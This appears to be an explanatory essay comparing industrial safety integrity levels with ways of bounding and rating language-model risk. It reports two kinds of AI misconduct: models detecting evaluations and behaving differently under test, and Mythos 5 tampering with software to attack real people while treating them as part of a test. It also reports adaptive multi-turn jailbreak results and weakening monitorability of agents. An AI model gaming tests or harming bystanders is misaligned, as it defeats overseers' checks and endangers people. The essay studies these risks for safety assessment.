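A capability level describes how dangerous the model could be, whereas a SIL describes how dependable the protection has to be. The closer analogue of a safety function is therefore the safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. If the filter lets through one such request in 1,000, its probability of failure on demand is 0.001, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Developers could set a target of this kind for each safeguard, but their capability levels do not include one.

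Developers can also change their own thresholds, whereas a press manufacturer can't change the SIL bands. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Feakins, Habli and Morgan would like industry standards for the individual hazards behind the developers' levels, similar to ISO 26262 for cars. Such standards would make the levels comparable between companies, but they wouldn't answer Redmill's objection to SILs that following a prescribed process does not show that the result is dependable.

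### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

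AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An AAL grades confidence in the audit's findings rather than the model's safety, so an AAL-4 audit could find that a model is dangerous. The same distinction appears in the formula for failure-free tests, where the failure probability p and the confidence C are separate numbers. A SIL sets a value for p and an AAL gives a rough, verbal version of C, and anyone who wants to rely on a claim about a model needs both.

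Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

### A number for tolerable risk

Neither developers' levels nor AALs specify how much risk is tolerable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss setting explicit risk limits, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. They consider such limits better founded than capability thresholds but harder to check, so they recommend that companies use a risk threshold to choose their capability thresholds and then base most decisions on capabilities.

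The number is hard to check. Suppose a regulator tolerates one catastrophe from a model every 10,000 years, the highest rate SIL 4 allows. A model that answers a billion queries a day gives 3.65 × 10¹⁵ answers in that time, and at most one of them may lead to a catastrophe.

Most dangerous answers would never lead to a catastrophe, because the user would also need materials, skill and the intention to cause harm. If one dangerous answer in a million led to a catastrophe, the limit would be one dangerous answer in every 3.7 billion answers. If one in a billion did, the limit would be one in 3.7 million. Testers can estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, but they have almost no data on how often such an answer leads to a catastrophe. By contrast, engineers know fairly well what happens to a hand that reaches the blade.

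Severity causes another problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. They propose the ALARP rule to solve this, but ALARP compares the cost of each safety measure with its benefit. If preventing a catastrophe is worth an infinite amount, no cost is disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding measures. ALARP helps only after someone puts a finite value on the loss.

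### Bounding the chance of a harmful answer

Unlike the press camera's network, a language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. Testers therefore have to consider both which prompts the model receives and how its answers to each prompt vary.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate bounds for a single fixed prompt. They start from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. Testers draw n answers and count the harmful ones. For a 95 percent interval, the upper bound is the failure probability at which a test would find so few harmful answers only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower bound is the probability at which a test would find so many only 2.5 percent of the time. If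 none of the answers is harmful, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is

1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is about 3.7 ÷ n when n is large. (The earlier test-length formula has 3 instead of 3.7 because it sets only an upper limit and can use the full 5 percent for it.) To show that a model answers one particular prompt harmfully less than once in a million times, testers would need 3.7 million harmless answers to that prompt.

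Nazeri and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if sampling finds none. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a search finds harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound that holds with certainty.

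The researchers guide the search by comparing the network's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. They explore likely branches whose activity resembles the harmful group's. With a poor guide, the search would find fewer harmful answers, but the bound would still be valid.

In one experiment, researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of a bomb, using a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9 percent for the probability of one. The search gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability could therefore be anywhere from one in 1.7 million to one in 20. These figures apply to one setting of the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. A developer relying on such figures would have to fix that setting as well as the model version.

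A SIL claim depends on the upper bound. The search can show that a model misses a target but not that it meets one, though developers can use the harmful answers it finds to retrain the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* adapts importance sampling, another way to study rare outputs, to language models. Testers sample from a distribution in which harmful answers are more common and then correct for the difference. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely there as in the real model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This needs fewer samples than waiting for rare answers from the real model, but it produces an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

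### From one prompt to many

People rarely send a model just one prompt. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whole conversations about 68 harmful goals, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then sampled sequences of questions in several ways. The simplest was to pick questions at random, sometimes adding a "jailbreak", which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards. In another, a simulated attacker moved closer to the goal after an answer and usually moved away from it after a refusal.

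For each goal and sampling method, they ran 50 conversations and calculated a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval. The table shows the median intervals for cybercrime.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Attacker who adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0 to 7% | 0 to 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 to 21% | 20 to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 to 31% | 32 to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 to 94% | 54 to 81% |

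These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The more lasting result is that the figures depend heavily on how testers choose the questions. Adapting to refusals made the attack much more successful against Claude Sonnet 4 but not against DeepSeek-R1, which seldom withstood even the simple attack. Wang and colleagues also found that models often answered a question in a longer conversation after refusing it on its own.

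If a model has no failures in 50 sampled conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 7 percent. As a probability of failure on demand, this would fall in the SIL 1 band, but the comparison would mean little because the sample does not represent ordinary use or the most skilled attackers.

Developers could also forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability p that the model gives a harmful output to each test query. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. On a logarithmic scale, the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Extending this line gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

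They tested the method on 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for such misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried for the worst query, 72 percent were that close. The other forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, which is the width of a SIL band. About a third of the worst-query forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

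A small risk per query can add up to a large risk over many queries. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

The forecasts assume that queries in use resemble those in the test. The experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* do not cover what happens when the kinds of queries change or when attackers adjust to the model's answers. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that when each sample is a different prompt, the pattern may reflect the set of prompts more than the model.

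### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Each of these calculations needs a judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues allow any judge, including a person, but most of their experiments use a list of three terms. For the bomb question, the list includes acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The search found an answer that gives the explosive, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. By this test, that useless answer counts as harmful, but a working recipe that avoided the three terms would not.

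For some of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one exact sentence, so the same instructions in a different order did not count. In a smaller experiment, they searched whole answers for a keyword. Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026), a failure is any answer that the judge does not label safe and coherent, so harmless nonsense can raise the failure rate.

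Judging errors matter more as the target gets stricter. For chemical and biological goals, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 0.1 to 10.6 percent, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50. If the judge was wrong about that conversation, the interval would be 0 to 7.1 percent. At a target of one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms for each permitted failure. People could check the flagged answers, but they would not see the harmful ones the judge missed.

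A better judge would still need a definition of harm. The causal definitions in the previous section depend on what would have happened otherwise, which can't be determined from the text of an answer. The judges in these studies assess only the text, so their figures are rates of forbidden text. These rates are a reasonable substitute for rates of harm when the text is bomb instructions, but less so for medical advice, because the same sentence can help one patient and injure another.

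### No fixed function, no stable profile

An industrial press is safe when it is stopped, and the closest equivalent for a language model is a refusal. But if a nurse asks for the antidote to an overdose, a refusal can be as harmful as a wrong answer. An engineer who assigned a safety integrity level (SIL) to "refuse dangerous requests" would need a separate function for "answer urgent medical questions", and the two could conflict. The list of functions would also keep growing as people found new uses for the model.

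The operational profile changes for the same reason. Testers can sample past conversations, but users may later connect the model to their email or give it control of a laboratory robot. A developer could limit the problem by certifying each use of the model separately, as the US aviation regulator does with software. The certificate would cover, for instance, a hospital's chatbot but not the model inside it.

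Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption that demands arrive independently of the system's weaknesses. Press operators don't look for gloves that the camera will miss, but attackers do look for prompts that will get past a filter. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents a way to forecast how an attack's success rate grows with repeated attempts. From 100 samples, the method predicted the success rate of attacks with 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Models that looked robust in standard tests could become much more vulnerable under repeated attempts. The forecast applies only to the kind of attack tested, so the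 failure rate can jump suddenly when someone publishes a better attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a relay, a language model may behave differently in a test than in use if something in its instructions reveals that it is being tested. Some Volkswagen diesel cars posed the same problem, because their software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them.

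The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from its good behaviour, although it does not mean that the model behaved differently. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support a failure probability below 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, and that suspicion alone would have made it behave well, only the other 40 are informative, and they support a limit of about 7 percent. Even those 40 may not be a fair sample, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning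 it. More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem. Testers would need tests that the model cannot tell from real use.

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, is also dangerous. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

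Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Excluding such failures from the count would leave out a kind that has already occurred outside a simulation.

As with the reactor's AI controller, designers can add a monitor that blocks dangerous actions. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, the monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Designers therefore cannot assume that a detection rate measured on one model will hold for its successor, because the same monitor may miss more.

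### What a "low" rating conveys

Without a usable failure rate, developers describe risk in words. Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that their developers did not intend. In its August report, the company bases that rating on a series of smaller claims. It considers unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

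Readers can interpret such words very differently. One reader might take them to mean a probability of 0.1 percent and a 70 percent chance of preventing the harm, which gives a risk of 0.03 percent. Another might take them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, which gives 2.25 percent. The second figure is 75 times the first, a difference of almost two SILs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher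 risk.

The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. A press can be low-risk because its interlock is dependable or because its motor is too weak to injure anyone. Fitting a stronger motor would invalidate the second argument but leave the first largely intact. If a model is low-risk mainly because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm, its rating is little evidence of the risk from its successor.

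The word "low" also does not convey how good the evidence is. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's estimate but had much less confidence in the case for it, and AALs are meant to express that distinction. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

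METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even well-informed reviewers could not settle which side of the threshold the models were on, whereas an engineer who has calculated a PFD can read the SIL from a table.

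A verbal rating is still useful because outsiders can learn from it what people who have seen the evidence believe. A figure such as 0.3 percent would look more precise but would have no more evidence behind it. But engineers cannot divide a verbal rating between safeguards, as they do with a required risk reduction, or check it against a count of failures.

### Which harms a level should cover

Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic harm, so a model could meet it and still regularly defame people or give bad medical advice. Whether a safety level should cover such harms depends on what people mean by AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast two views. On the "Safety Conception", AI safety is research to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. On the "Catastrophic Conception", it is mainly or only about catastrophic harm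 from future systems.

The case for the narrower view is that a disaster on the scale of human extinction would be permanent and that a broad field might neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field would still prioritize catastrophic risks if working on them reduced harm the most. They also argue that catastrophic harms and other harms often have the same source. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. Finally, they worry that companies could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective rules for their current products.

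Their reply depends on people being able to compare the merits of very different projects, but nobody can measure how much a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Most of the money could then go to measurable harms simply because they are measurable. This is a reason to reserve some effort for catastrophic risks, but not to leave everyday harms out of a safety level.

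Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power. Their objection is about what counts as AI safety research, so engineers can still use integrity levels for the hazards they know how to analyse without claiming that these are the only ones.

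SILs cover both minor and severe injuries, as the bench press and the large press illustrate. A scale for language models could likewise set separate targets for insults, wrong advice on doses and help with weapons. The levels AI developers use mostly begin with severe harms, and some safety researchers define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask whether a fault in a model's goals becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale, and who decides.

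People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a model has caused a catastrophe, depending on whether they count deaths per event or per year. Suppose a model answers ten million medical questions a day and one answer in a million leads to a death. That is ten deaths a day, or 3,650 a year, which is a catastrophe if the definition counts deaths per year but not if it counts them per event.
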